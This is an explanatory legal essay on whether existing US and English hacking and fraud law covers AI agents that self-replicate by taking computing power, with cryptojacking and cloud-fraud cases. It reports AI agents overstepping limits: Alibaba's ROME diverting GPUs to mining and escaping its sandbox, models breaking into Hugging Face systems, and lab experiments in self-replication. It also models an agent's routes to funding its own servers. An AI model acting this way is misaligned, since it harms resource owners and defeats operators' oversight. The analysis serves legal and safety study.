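# Whether existing fraud and computer misuse law covers AI systems that acquire resources illegally

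## What replication red lines forbid and what makes an act a crime

An AI system replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it browse, run programs, send messages and spend money over many steps without a person approving each one. The core of the model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and an agent that has both can start a copy of itself.

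Some scientists, campaigners and officials want a replication red line, which would forbid AI systems from copying themselves, or keeping themselves running, without human approval. They worry about losing control. The operator, meaning the person or company that sets an agent running, can normally stop it by switching off the machine or closing the account, but cannot do this for copies on machines the operator doesn't know about.

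An AI system that copies itself needs computers to run the copy on, and computers cost money. People who write about runaway agents tend to imagine them hijacking servers, opening accounts under false names and running scams. These acts already sound like crimes, and the statutes against fraud and hacking are older than language models. Some therefore claim that a new rule against replication would matter mainly for an agent that pays for its computing with money it obtained lawfully. Whether they are right depends on how far the existing offences reach (here, mainly in United States federal law and the law of England and Wales), and on whether anybody can be convicted of them when software carried out the act.

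### The wording of the red lines

The best-known wording comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The copying line does not address the computer that the copy runs on or the money that pays for it. Those concerns fall under separate headings, one against actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence, and another against autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An agent that copied itself onto one idle server it had taken over, and did little damage there, would cross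 the copying line but perhaps neither of the others.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society (2025) launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly with the support of more than 300 prominent figures. The call asks governments to agree on red lines but names none. One example in its questions and answers again concerns replication. It would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say they do not endorse any specific red line. This example does not mention acquiring resources either, although neighbouring ones touch on ways of getting them: mass campaigns to trick people out of their login details, and systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly listed unauthorised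 self-replication and breaking into computer systems as separate boundaries.

Laboratories and evaluators that test for self-replication often define it more broadly. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, one evaluator's early attempt to sketch a danger threshold, concerned agents that "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described "rogue replication" as a threat from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more narrowly, as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision.

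The most explicit text on resources is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for. The framework defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself, resist being shut down, "acquire resources" to sustain and expand its operations, and "commit illegal activities" that together cause severe harm. Severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the definition joins these conditions with "and", read literally it would exclude an agent that grew entirely on honest earnings, as well as one that defrauded a cloud provider of a few thousand dollars. OpenAI also classed the capability as a research category, a step below the categories that can delay a release.

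The proposals that come closest to being rules forbid AI systems from copying themselves but leave out acquiring resources. The definitions that include acquiring resources are mostly criteria for testing. None of these proposals or definitions is law, though some draft bills and statutes would turn a red line into law.

The red lines also differ from criminal law in two other ways. First, the IDAIS line and the campaign's example both concern what a system is able to do, so a developer could breach them by building a system that can copy itself but never does. Offences such as theft and hacking require an act or an attempt. Second, neither text specifies whose approval counts. A fraudster who tells his agent to copy itself onto hijacked machines has given explicit human approval, so on a literal reading a red line against unapproved copying does not forbid this, although the hacking statutes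 do.

### How much of this AI systems can do

In tests, current AI systems can do much of the work of replicating themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a set of tasks called RepliBench, which includes passing the identity checks that financial services impose on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on eleven of these tasks, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, where most of the possible offences lie. They did worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to manage any of this under real conditions.

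Models have since improved at the later steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that models had broken into servers and started working copies there. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The servers were deliberately weak and lacked the defences a real company would have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified evaluations. Zhou and Freeman expected much smaller models to reach the same level by about the end of the year. Their tests were also easier than real conditions, because the researchers had removed some security steps, according to the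 Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

These experiments make the legal question a practical one, although they don't establish that an agent could replicate against well-defended targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models under test have already got into real systems by mistake.

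### What a prosecutor has to prove

Air and colleagues committed no crime, because they built the target servers themselves and the models therefore had permission to break in. The same commands could be a crime without that permission.

For most offences, prosecutors in the United States and in England and Wales must prove both a forbidden act and a mental element against a particular person. An American jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges usually tell jurors that they must be sure of it.

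Under the Theft Act 1968, for example, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, with the intention of permanently depriving the owner of it. A man who rides off on a bicycle left outside a shop is guilty of theft if he knew it was a stranger's and meant to keep it. If he honestly thought it was his own, he is not guilty, even though his actions and the owner's loss are the same.

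The forbidden act usually includes a circumstance as well as a physical movement, such as the owner's lack of consent, and for some offences it also includes a result, such as damage. The mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea*, varies more. Some offences require intention or knowledge of a particular fact. Others require only recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Carelessness is not enough for theft or fraud. For some offences, mostly regulatory ones such as speeding, prosecutors need not prove a guilty state of mind at all. A legislature could in principle write a replication rule this way.

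In general, the mental element of a crime must be present at the time of the act. This rule is hard to apply when software acts on its own. An operator may start an agent in March with no criminal intent, and the agent may break into a server in June while the operator is asleep. The operator's liability will then depend heavily on what they intended in March, what they knew by May and what they chose not to find out.

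A prosecution also requires a defendant, who can be a human or a company. The US Dictionary Act and the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, which define common words used in other statutes, both extend "person" to corporations unless the context indicates otherwise, but neither extends it to software. An AI system can't stand trial, and it owns no property with which to pay a fine. People disagree about whether a model that plans a deception has an intention in any serious sense, but a court could not convict the model even if everyone agreed that it did.

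The threat of punishment would do little to deter an AI system in any case. Rohlf, a security specialist who thinks most fears of runaway AI are overblown, still doubted in his blog post *AI Replication* (2024) that the prospect of arrest would deter an agent from cybercrime. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," he wrote. Punishment can deter a company, which is also an abstraction, because it has money to lose and managers who worry about losing it.

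Whether the act is criminal and whether someone can be convicted are therefore separate questions. If nobody had the required state of mind, there may be no complete offence, even if it looks like one to the victim. A conditional test avoids this problem. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if conducted by a human". The same test works for hacking and fraud. From here on, an act counts as criminal if a human who did the same thing with the knowledge and purpose the offence requires would be guilty of that offence.

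If a woman instructs an AI agent to hijack a server, the act is criminal and she is the defendant, much as if she had sent a small child through a window to steal silver. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent, meaning someone without guilt through whom a guilty person commits the offence. The case is hard when nobody told the AI agent to hijack the server, because its conduct may closely match the statute even though no human had the state of mind that the statute requires.

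The claim about honest self-funding concerns conduct that no offence covers. It could be correct and still miss a larger problem if nobody can be convicted for the conduct that offences do cover. We first have to establish which acts are criminal, because a lawful purchase has no defendant, and then consider the people and companies behind the agent.

### An agent that needs a server

Suppose an operator downloads an open-weight model, builds an agent on it, gives it a general task and a small prepaid budget, and stops monitoring it. The budget runs low, and to keep running, the agent needs a rented server with eight GPUs, the specialised chips that perform the model's calculations. Because the developer has published the weights, copying them will normally wrong nobody, so any offence must lie in how the agent gets the server.

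The usual benchmark for rental prices is Nvidia's H100 chip. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The rental company Massed Compute listed the chip at $2.73 that month (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026). At a round $2.75 each, the server's eight chips cost $22 an hour, $528 a day, or $15,840 over 30 days. At the advertised median, the 30-day bill would be about $20,300. The H100 had a further weekly price rise in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), so $2.75 is, if anything, low.

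The number of GPUs is an assumption, chosen to represent a large model. The open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested needed only one or two. A single A100, an older chip that Mills lists at $1.35 an hour, would cost $972 over the same 30 days. An agent that ran on a smaller model would have to steal or earn far less.

Rohlf named legitimate work, cybercrime for revenue and the exploitation of other people's systems as ways for an agent to get computing power. He also remarked that it would probably have trouble opening an ordinary bank account without resorting to identity theft. If false accounts count as a route of their own, the agent has four ways to its server:

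- It breaks into a company's eight-GPU machine and runs there. It pays nothing, and the owner loses the use of equipment that would rent for $528 a day.
- It opens an account with a cloud provider by deception, using an invented customer or a real person's card details. If nobody pays the bill, somebody is short $15,840 after 30 days: the provider, the cardholder or the cardholder's bank.
- It runs a scam and pays the provider in full with the takings. Thirty-two victims who sent $500 each would cover the month. The provider has a good customer and may never learn where the money came from.
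- It does paid work, such as writing software, and buys the server with what it earns. It has to clear $22 for every hour of the day and night, and no one is cheated.

Real cases could easily mix lawful and unlawful acts. An agent might earn the whole $15,840 by honest work but open its cloud account in the name of a person who doesn't exist. Self-funding is strictly lawful only if the agent commits no offence in earning the money or in buying computing power with it. The false name leaves that in doubt, even if the agent pays every invoice on time.

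## Taking computing power: hacking and cryptojacking offences

An AI agent that breaks into a company's eight-GPU server and runs there at the owner's expense is doing what hackers did long before language models existed. Many intruders have little interest in a machine's files and want only its processing power. They now often use it for cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. The computers do calculations that help maintain a digital currency's records, and whoever controls the mining program receives new coins in return. An agent would instead use the stolen computing time to run its own model. Few hacking offences depend on what the intruder runs, so the cryptojacking cases are a fair guide to how a court would see the agent's conduct.

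### The American offences

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, applies to nearly every machine on the internet. The official text, GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, defines a "protected computer" to include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce. The Act's several offences differ in what the intruder must obtain, intend or damage.

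Section 1030(a)(2) is probably the easiest offence to prove. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information from it. The information need not be secret or valuable. A Senate committee explained in 1986 that merely looking at data counts as obtaining it, so an agent that broke into a server and read a list of its installed software would probably have done enough. The charge is slightly artificial, because computing power isn't information, but prosecutors don't have to prove any minimum value. The maximum sentence also rises if the offender acted for private financial gain, and a prosecutor could argue that avoiding a rental bill of $528 a day qualifies.

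Section 1030(a)(4) describes the taking itself better. It covers a person who knowingly, and with intent to defraud, accesses a protected computer without authorisation and by doing so furthers the fraud and obtains "anything of value". Computing time has value, but Congress made an exception for schemes in which the thing obtained "consists only of the use of the computer" and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in any one-year period. Until 1996 the exception had no ceiling, so nobody could commit this offence by taking computer time alone. Congress added the $5,000 limit after senators noted that hackers had broken into Cray supercomputers to run password-cracking programs and had used computer time worth far more than that.

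The example server rents for $22 an hour, so the agent would pass the $5,000 limit after about 227 hours, halfway through its tenth day. By day 30 it would have taken $15,840 worth of computing time, more than three times the limit. An agent small enough to run on a single A100 chip, at $1.35 an hour, would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, to reach the limit.

That calculation assumes that the time is worth its rental price, but the Act does not specify how to value it. If the server was idle, its owner may have lost only the electricity, perhaps a dollar or so an hour. However, the exception refers to the value of the use, which suggests that the measure is what the time would cost to buy rather than what the owner lost.

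An agent that moves between servers is a harder case. It might spend a week on one company's server and a week on another's, without taking $5,000 worth of computing power from either. The exception refers to "the computer" in the singular, but under the Dictionary Act a singular word normally includes the plural, so a prosecutor could argue for adding together the value taken from each server.

The exception also fits a self-hosting agent better than a cryptojacker. A cryptojacker uses the computer to get coins, and a prosecutor can argue that the coins were the object of the fraud. An agent that uses the computer only to run itself obtains nothing except that use, unless it also takes passwords or data.

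The other basis for a charge is damage, under section 1030(a)(5). The Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. If the agent occupies all eight GPUs and the owner's jobs slow down or stop, the system is less available. The case for damage is weaker if nobody was using the machine, although a prosecutor might argue that altering the system's settings or records impairs its integrity.

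Congress graded this offence by state of mind. It is most serious when the offender intends the damage, and less serious when the offender intentionally breaks into a system and recklessly damages it. A person who intentionally breaks in and causes both damage and loss commits a lesser offence even if the damage was accidental.

The heavier penalties depend on certain harms, one of which is a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system, so a few days of consultants' fees could reach that figure even if the computing time was worth only $100. Another is damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, which has no dollar minimum. An agent that copied itself onto ten machines and slowed each one down could meet this condition without costing any owner much.

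The CFAA has been applied to self-copying software before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread on its own across university, government and military computers and clogged many of them. A court of appeals upheld his conviction in 1991. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law-firm analysis, cites the decision as guidance for AI cases because Morris's program did its damage without further direction from him. Prosecutors charged Morris with getting into computers without authorisation and stopping other people from using them. His program did this by copying itself, but they did not need a law against replication to charge him.

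The government seems to think that the CFAA applies to AI agents too. According to Cohen and colleagues, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of the existing CFAA against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer.

During the nine days covered by the $5,000 exception, an intruding agent's conduct could therefore still fall under (a)(2), and under (a)(5) if it impaired anything. State law may be more direct. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to use computer services knowingly and without permission, which describes stolen GPU time whether or not the agent obtained information or caused damage. If the agent got in by lying to a provider, prosecutors could charge wire fraud, which has no minimum value either.

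### English law and the treaties

Prosecutors in England and Wales have less to prove. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not obtain or damage anything, or even gain access. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance for prosecutors points out that the computer performing the function can be the offender's own. An agent that tried a stolen password on a company's server and failed would have done what section 1 forbids, even though the company lost nothing.

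The demanding requirement in section 1 is that the offender must know the access is unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough. Knowledge is hardest to prove when no human ordered the intrusion.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must either intend to impair the computer's operation or hinder access to its programs or data, or be reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough, so the section would easily cover an agent that displaced the owner's work from the GPUs for a weekend.

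An older English offence fits stolen computing fairly well. Section 13 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it a crime to use any amount of electricity dishonestly and without due authority, and an eight-GPU server uses a lot.

The table compares the computer offences most likely to apply.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must show about the taking | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
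| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Some information, of any value | 1 year, or 5 if the motive was private financial gain, the access furthered another crime or tort, or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| CFAA (a)(4), fraud | Something of value; if only computer use, over $5,000 worth in a year | 5 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | Impairment of data or a system | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm such as $5,000 of loss or ten damaged computers; more if the offender causes death or serious injury |
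| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Impairment of data or a system | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), other damage | Impairment and some loss | 1 year |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Nothing beyond the intended access | 2 years |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 2 | Intent to commit or assist a further serious offence, such as fraud | 5 years |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Intent to impair a computer, or recklessness about it | 10 years |

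Other countries have similar offences, largely because of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. Some eighty countries have joined, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Article 2 requires them to criminalise intentional access to all or part of a computer system "without right", though they may limit the offence to intruders who get past security measures or have a dishonest intent. Article 5 requires them to criminalise seriously hindering a computer system by tampering with data. An agent that hid on a spare server might hinder nothing, but it would still fall under Article 2. The convention has no separate offence of taking computing time.

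The United Nations General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Its provisions on illegal access and interference with computer systems closely follow the Budapest wording. More than sixty states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and it was not yet in force at the end of that year. For stolen computing power, the new treaty would do more to widen cooperation between countries than to create new crimes. That could be useful, since an agent's operator, victim and server may well be in three different countries.

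### Cryptojackers in court

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, a Minnesota e-commerce and payments company, in February 2020. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he repeatedly got into the company's Amazon Web Services account and used its cloud computers to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He cashed out just over $7,000 and cost Digital River more than $45,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2025). He pleaded guilty to one count of computer fraud. The court had not yet scheduled his sentencing when prosecutors announced the plea.

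Armbrust's scheme was profitable only because Digital River was billed for the computing. If he had paid for it himself, he would have lost about $38,000. An agent running a language model on that account could have run up the same $45,000 bill, which would cover the example server for about 85 days at $22 an hour.

A Ukrainian case was much larger. Police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said he was believed to have mined over $2 million in cryptocurrency, in a statement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Ukrainian police put the figure at nearly $2 million over two years, according to OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024). He faced a charge of unauthorised interference with information and communication networks under Article 361 of Ukraine's Criminal Code, according to SoS-VO's *Hacker Spins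 up 1 million Virtual Servers to Illegally Mine Crypto*. These are allegations at the point of arrest, and the sums are his alleged gains, which may be far below the account holders' losses. Those losses would be about $13 million if Armbrust's ratio held.

The scheme in that case began in 2021, and the cloud provider first told Europol about the compromised accounts in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. Police made the arrest a year later. Nobody doubted that the conduct was criminal, but an agent that needed only a month on a stolen server could have moved on many times before the arrest.

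Sentences can fall far below the maximum. Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of cloud computing by fraud and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He received a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*. In England, a young man wrote a program for flooding computers with traffic, which he and his customers used in 1.7 million attacks. He admitted offences under section 1 and section 3. His sentence after an appeal was 21 months, as the Crown Prosecution Service notes.

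### Mining in visitors' browsers

Someone can mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers without breaking into them. Coinhive, a service launched in September 2017, gave website owners code that made visitors' browsers mine the cryptocurrency Monero while the page was open. The owner kept 70% of the proceeds and Coinhive took the rest. A Japanese man who ran a website about music made with voice-synthesis software installed the code without telling his visitors.

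Prosecutors charged him under a provision of Japan's Penal Code aimed at malicious software. It punishes people who, without legitimate grounds, store programs that give "unauthorized commands" to make a computer act against its user's intention. The Yokohama District Court acquitted him, but the Tokyo High Court convicted him and fined him 100,000 yen, about $900. On 20 January 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) unanimously restored the acquittal.

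The judges treated the provision as having two requirements. They agreed with the prosecution that the program acted against users' intentions, because the site neither mentioned mining nor asked for consent, and ordinary people at the time did not know that websites made money this way. But they held that commands are "unauthorized" only if the program is socially unacceptable, and that this one was not. The man had limited the code's use of visitors' processors, so the slowdown and extra power use were too small for visitors to notice. Online advertisements also run on visitors' computers without prior consent and impose about the same load. The judges added that websites need a way to earn money and that mining itself helps keep a cryptocurrency reliable.

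Abe's *Japan Supreme Court acquits defendant in Coinhive case* describes sharp disagreement over the case. Prosecutors called the scheme salami-slicing, meaning many tiny takings that add up, and warned that an acquittal would invite people everywhere to use Japanese processors without permission. The defence replied that running a script on one's own website was completely different from cryptojacking. Some commentators thought the result might change if a program used much more of the processor and memory.

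An agent that took over an eight-GPU server could hardly rely on the reasoning in the Coinhive judgment. A large model would put a heavy load on the chips, the server's owner would not have chosen to visit a website, and the arrangement would not resemble an advertisement. Getting past a password is also a separate offence under Japan's 1999 statute on unauthorised access. The judgment would matter more for an agent that ran a popular website and split its calculations into small pieces for thousands of visitors' browsers. It is unclear whether anyone could run a useful model that way, but if the load on each visitor was light enough, a Japanese court might find the arrangement hard to distinguish from Coinhive.

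English prosecutors would have to show that the website's owner knew visitors had not consented to the program's use of their computers. The owner would presumably answer that everybody who opens a web page expects it to run some code. Prosecutors would not have to show that the program was socially unacceptable, because neither section 1 nor section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act contains such a test.

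### When the agent was allowed to use the computer

Prosecutors have an easier case when an AI agent breaks into a computer than when it misuses one it already has permission to use. Many agents have permission to use the powerful computers their operators run them on, and an agent might use those computers for a purpose that nobody approved.

In the United States, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) largely settles how the CFAA treats this. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the part of (a)(2) that covers a person who "exceeds authorized access". Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* explains that six of the nine justices rejected the government's reading. They held that a person exceeds authorised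 access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his improper motive did not mean he had exceeded his access.

Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may enter a system, or a part of it, or may not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) notes that the same test applies to access "without authorization", so prosecutors can't avoid it by relying on that phrase instead. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision because the lower court's approach had let private companies make their own terms of use criminally enforceable. In a footnote, the justices left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and written policies can too.

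*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an agent doing something similar with GPUs. The researchers trained a model called ROME by reinforcement learning, which means letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour succeeds. The company's cloud firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining and some like attempts to reach internal parts of the network. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but training records showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted training GPUs to mining, and in one instance it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

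The researchers do not say how many GPU hours the mining used, how many coins it produced or whose wallet would have received them. Their account is good evidence that an agent can start misusing its operator's machines without being instructed to, but it provides little evidence of what the misuse cost.

Chinese law presumably governed the real incident, but if a human engineer had done the same thing under American law, the mining alone would probably not be an access offence, provided he had permission to run programs on those GPUs. His employer had never approved mining, but after *Van Buren* an unapproved purpose does not turn permitted access into hacking. "Exceeding authorized access" also means obtaining or altering information that is off limits, and GPU time isn't information. Section 1030(a)(4) also requires access that is unauthorised or exceeds what the user is allowed, so even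 a $5 million diversion of machines he was permitted to use could fall outside it.

The answer changes if he had to get past a barrier. The Alibaba team wrote that ROME's behaviour went outside its intended sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent was supposed to run its code. Their account does not make clear whether the GPUs used for mining were inside it. If the GPUs were outside and the agent had no permission to reach them, (a)(2) could apply once it obtained any information there. The attempts to reach internal parts of the network are a stronger basis for a charge than the mining, since the CFAA also punishes attempts. If the only barrier was a written rule that the agent should stay in its sandbox, the case would depend on whether such a rule alone can make access unauthorised, which the Supreme Court left open.

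Authorization was a simpler question in the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company that had not given them permission. The models' access to those systems was clearly unauthorized, though who could be charged is a separate question.

The American hacking offence in section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require unauthorised access. A person commits it by knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Taking GPUs away from a training run might cause damage by impairing a system's availability. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer intended the impairment, and someone mining in secret generally hopes that nobody will notice a slowdown. California's offence of using computer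 services without permission looks like a better fit, because it covers the use itself and doesn't require a break-in.

English courts have struggled with insiders as well. In *DPP v Bignell*, two police officers had a computer operator look up information on the police national computer for their private use, and the court found no offence under section 1. The House of Lords later held in *Allison* that an employee authorised to see certain client accounts did commit the offence by opening data she knew she had no authority to access. The Crown Prosecution Service reads *Allison* as requiring the employer to have clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. An employer that wants section 1 to cover misuse by its staff therefore has to write those limits down.

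Section 3 could apply to the ROME facts even if section 1 did not, because it covers unauthorised acts as well as unauthorised access. An engineer may be allowed to train models on a cluster but not to mine cryptocurrency on it. If he knew that and consciously took an unjustified risk of delaying his employer's training run, he could be guilty even if he was authorised to access every machine. He might also be guilty of dishonestly using his employer's electricity. On these facts, English law goes noticeably further than the CFAA.

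In *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, a doctoral thesis on section 1 of the English Act, Wilson (2019) argues that the offence is already too broad. Owners can define authorisation through terms of service and internal policies, so what would otherwise be a civil wrong becomes a crime merely because the person used a computer. Much of the support for *Van Buren* came from the same worry that private rules would become criminal law. Congress could close the American gap by making it a federal crime to use a permitted computer for an unapproved purpose, but the offence would also cover an employee who leaves a personal video rendering overnight on the office workstation.

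A case like ROME might never reach a prosecutor under either system, because Alibaba both operated the agent and owned the GPUs. A company in that position can change its firewall rules and retrain the model without reporting the incident to the police.

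## Fraudulent accounts, false identities and stolen credentials

An agent doesn't need to break into a server if it can persuade a company to rent it one. Cloud providers sell computing power to strangers over the internet, and some bill at the end of the month. For the example agent, a month of credit is worth $15,840. American prosecutors have brought wire fraud charges against people who obtained cloud computing by lying.

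### Wire fraud and the unpaid cloud bill

Charles Parks, the Nebraska man sentenced to a year and a day for cryptojacking, was not charged with hacking. Between January and August 2021 he registered numerous accounts with two well-known cloud providers under various names, email addresses and corporate affiliations, including two companies of his own, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, neither the training company nor the students existed.

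Stories like this got him higher levels of service and permission to pay later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleged in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). When the providers asked about his odd usage and growing debts, he put them off. He used the $3.5 million of computing power to mine Ether, Litecoin and Monero, turned the coins into dollars, and bought a Mercedes, jewellery and first-class hotel rooms. In a YouTube video he boasted that he had spent ten days writing "a really nice crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of the year.

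Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. In December 2024 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. At sentencing in August 2025 the judge also ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes, and postponed deciding the amount of restitution. At the prices used here, $3.5 million would rent about 220 eight-GPU servers for a month, enough to run that many copies of the example agent.

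If Parks had gone to trial, prosecutors would have had to prove five things under section 1343 of the federal criminal code, including a scheme to deceive and a material falsehood. The scheme need not succeed, so an agent that sent a provider a false application would meet that requirement even if the provider rejected it. A falsehood is material, roughly, if it could influence the provider's decision. The story about the 10,000 students easily qualifies because it explained why a new customer wanted so much computing power.

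The object of the scheme had to be money or property, here the computing services and the payment that Parks avoided. He also had to act with intent to defraud. A customer who means to pay when he signs up but later runs out of money lacks that intent, so he has broken a contract but has not committed fraud. Finally, Parks had to use an electronic communication that crossed a state or national border, such as a web form sent to a provider in another state.

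The example agent's conduct would meet the same five requirements if it signed up as an invented company knowing that nobody would pay. The case would be weaker if the agent had $500 left and a realistic plan to earn the rest before the invoice arrived, because it would have lied about who it was but meant to pay.

### Ho Jun Jia

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, carried out a similar scheme in the name of Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho had opened an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account under his own name in 2016, but the company barred him a few months later because he could not pay. In 2017 he forged American driving licences for users of a dark-web forum. The forum's owner rewarded him with the names, addresses and card details of 70 people, including Merrill.

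According to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022), Ho then got into Merrill's American Express account through its log-in recovery process, diverted the emails to himself, and opened a new AWS account as Merrill. Whenever AWS suspended the account to verify the customer, he took the necessary documents from Merrill's card account, and he forged a driving licence using a photograph he had found online. In December 2017 he used about $1.87 million of computing. After the charges to Merrill's card failed, Ho persuaded AWS to continue the service and used another $3.21 million in January, well over half of the total, before the company cut him off.

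He used the same trick on Google for about $250,000, and on AWS again in the name of a man called Harold Borland, this time for $21. Including Google's share, the total was about $5.4 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024). Merrill lost nothing because the companies refunded the payments, according to The Star (2022).

A Singapore court sentenced Ho to ten years in prison. He had pleaded guilty to twelve charges, six of them for unauthorised access to computer material and others for cheating and drug consumption. Each charge carried a maximum of five years for cheating by impersonation and two for unauthorised access, so the judge must have ordered several terms to run consecutively. She emphasised the scale and sophistication of the offending and noted that Ho had repaid nobody. Ho had stolen an identity and broken into another man's card account, and Parks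 faced no drug charges. But the two men did much the same thing to their cloud providers, and Ho's sentence was about ten times as long.

Like Armbrust, both men mined coins worth far less than the computing they took. Parks got less than 30 cents' worth of coins for each dollar of computing. Ho took services worth about S$7.5 million, and his coins were worth between S$818,000 and S$2.14 million at the time. He had mined only part of those coins on the fraudulent accounts. An AI agent that used the computing power to run itself, instead of mining, would get at least three times as much value from the fraud.

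### Other people's identities and invented ones

The United States had also indicted Ho, on fourteen counts. The Register's *US charges Singapore coin miner with conning cloud firms* (2019) lists eight counts of wire fraud, four of access device fraud and two of aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors add the last two charges when a fraudster uses someone else's card or name, and an AI agent that needs to look like a paying customer might use both.

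An access device is a card, account number, code or other means of account access that can be used to obtain money, goods or services. Section 1029 makes it a crime to obtain $1,000 or more in a year by using a stolen access device with intent to defraud. The example agent would pass $1,000 in about 46 hours, far sooner than it would reach the CFAA's $5,000 threshold for computer time.

Section 1028 covers identity documents and identifying information, and section 1028A adds a fixed penalty when someone uses a real person's identity to commit certain other felonies, including wire fraud. The charges therefore depend on whether the customer's identity is invented or belongs to a real person.

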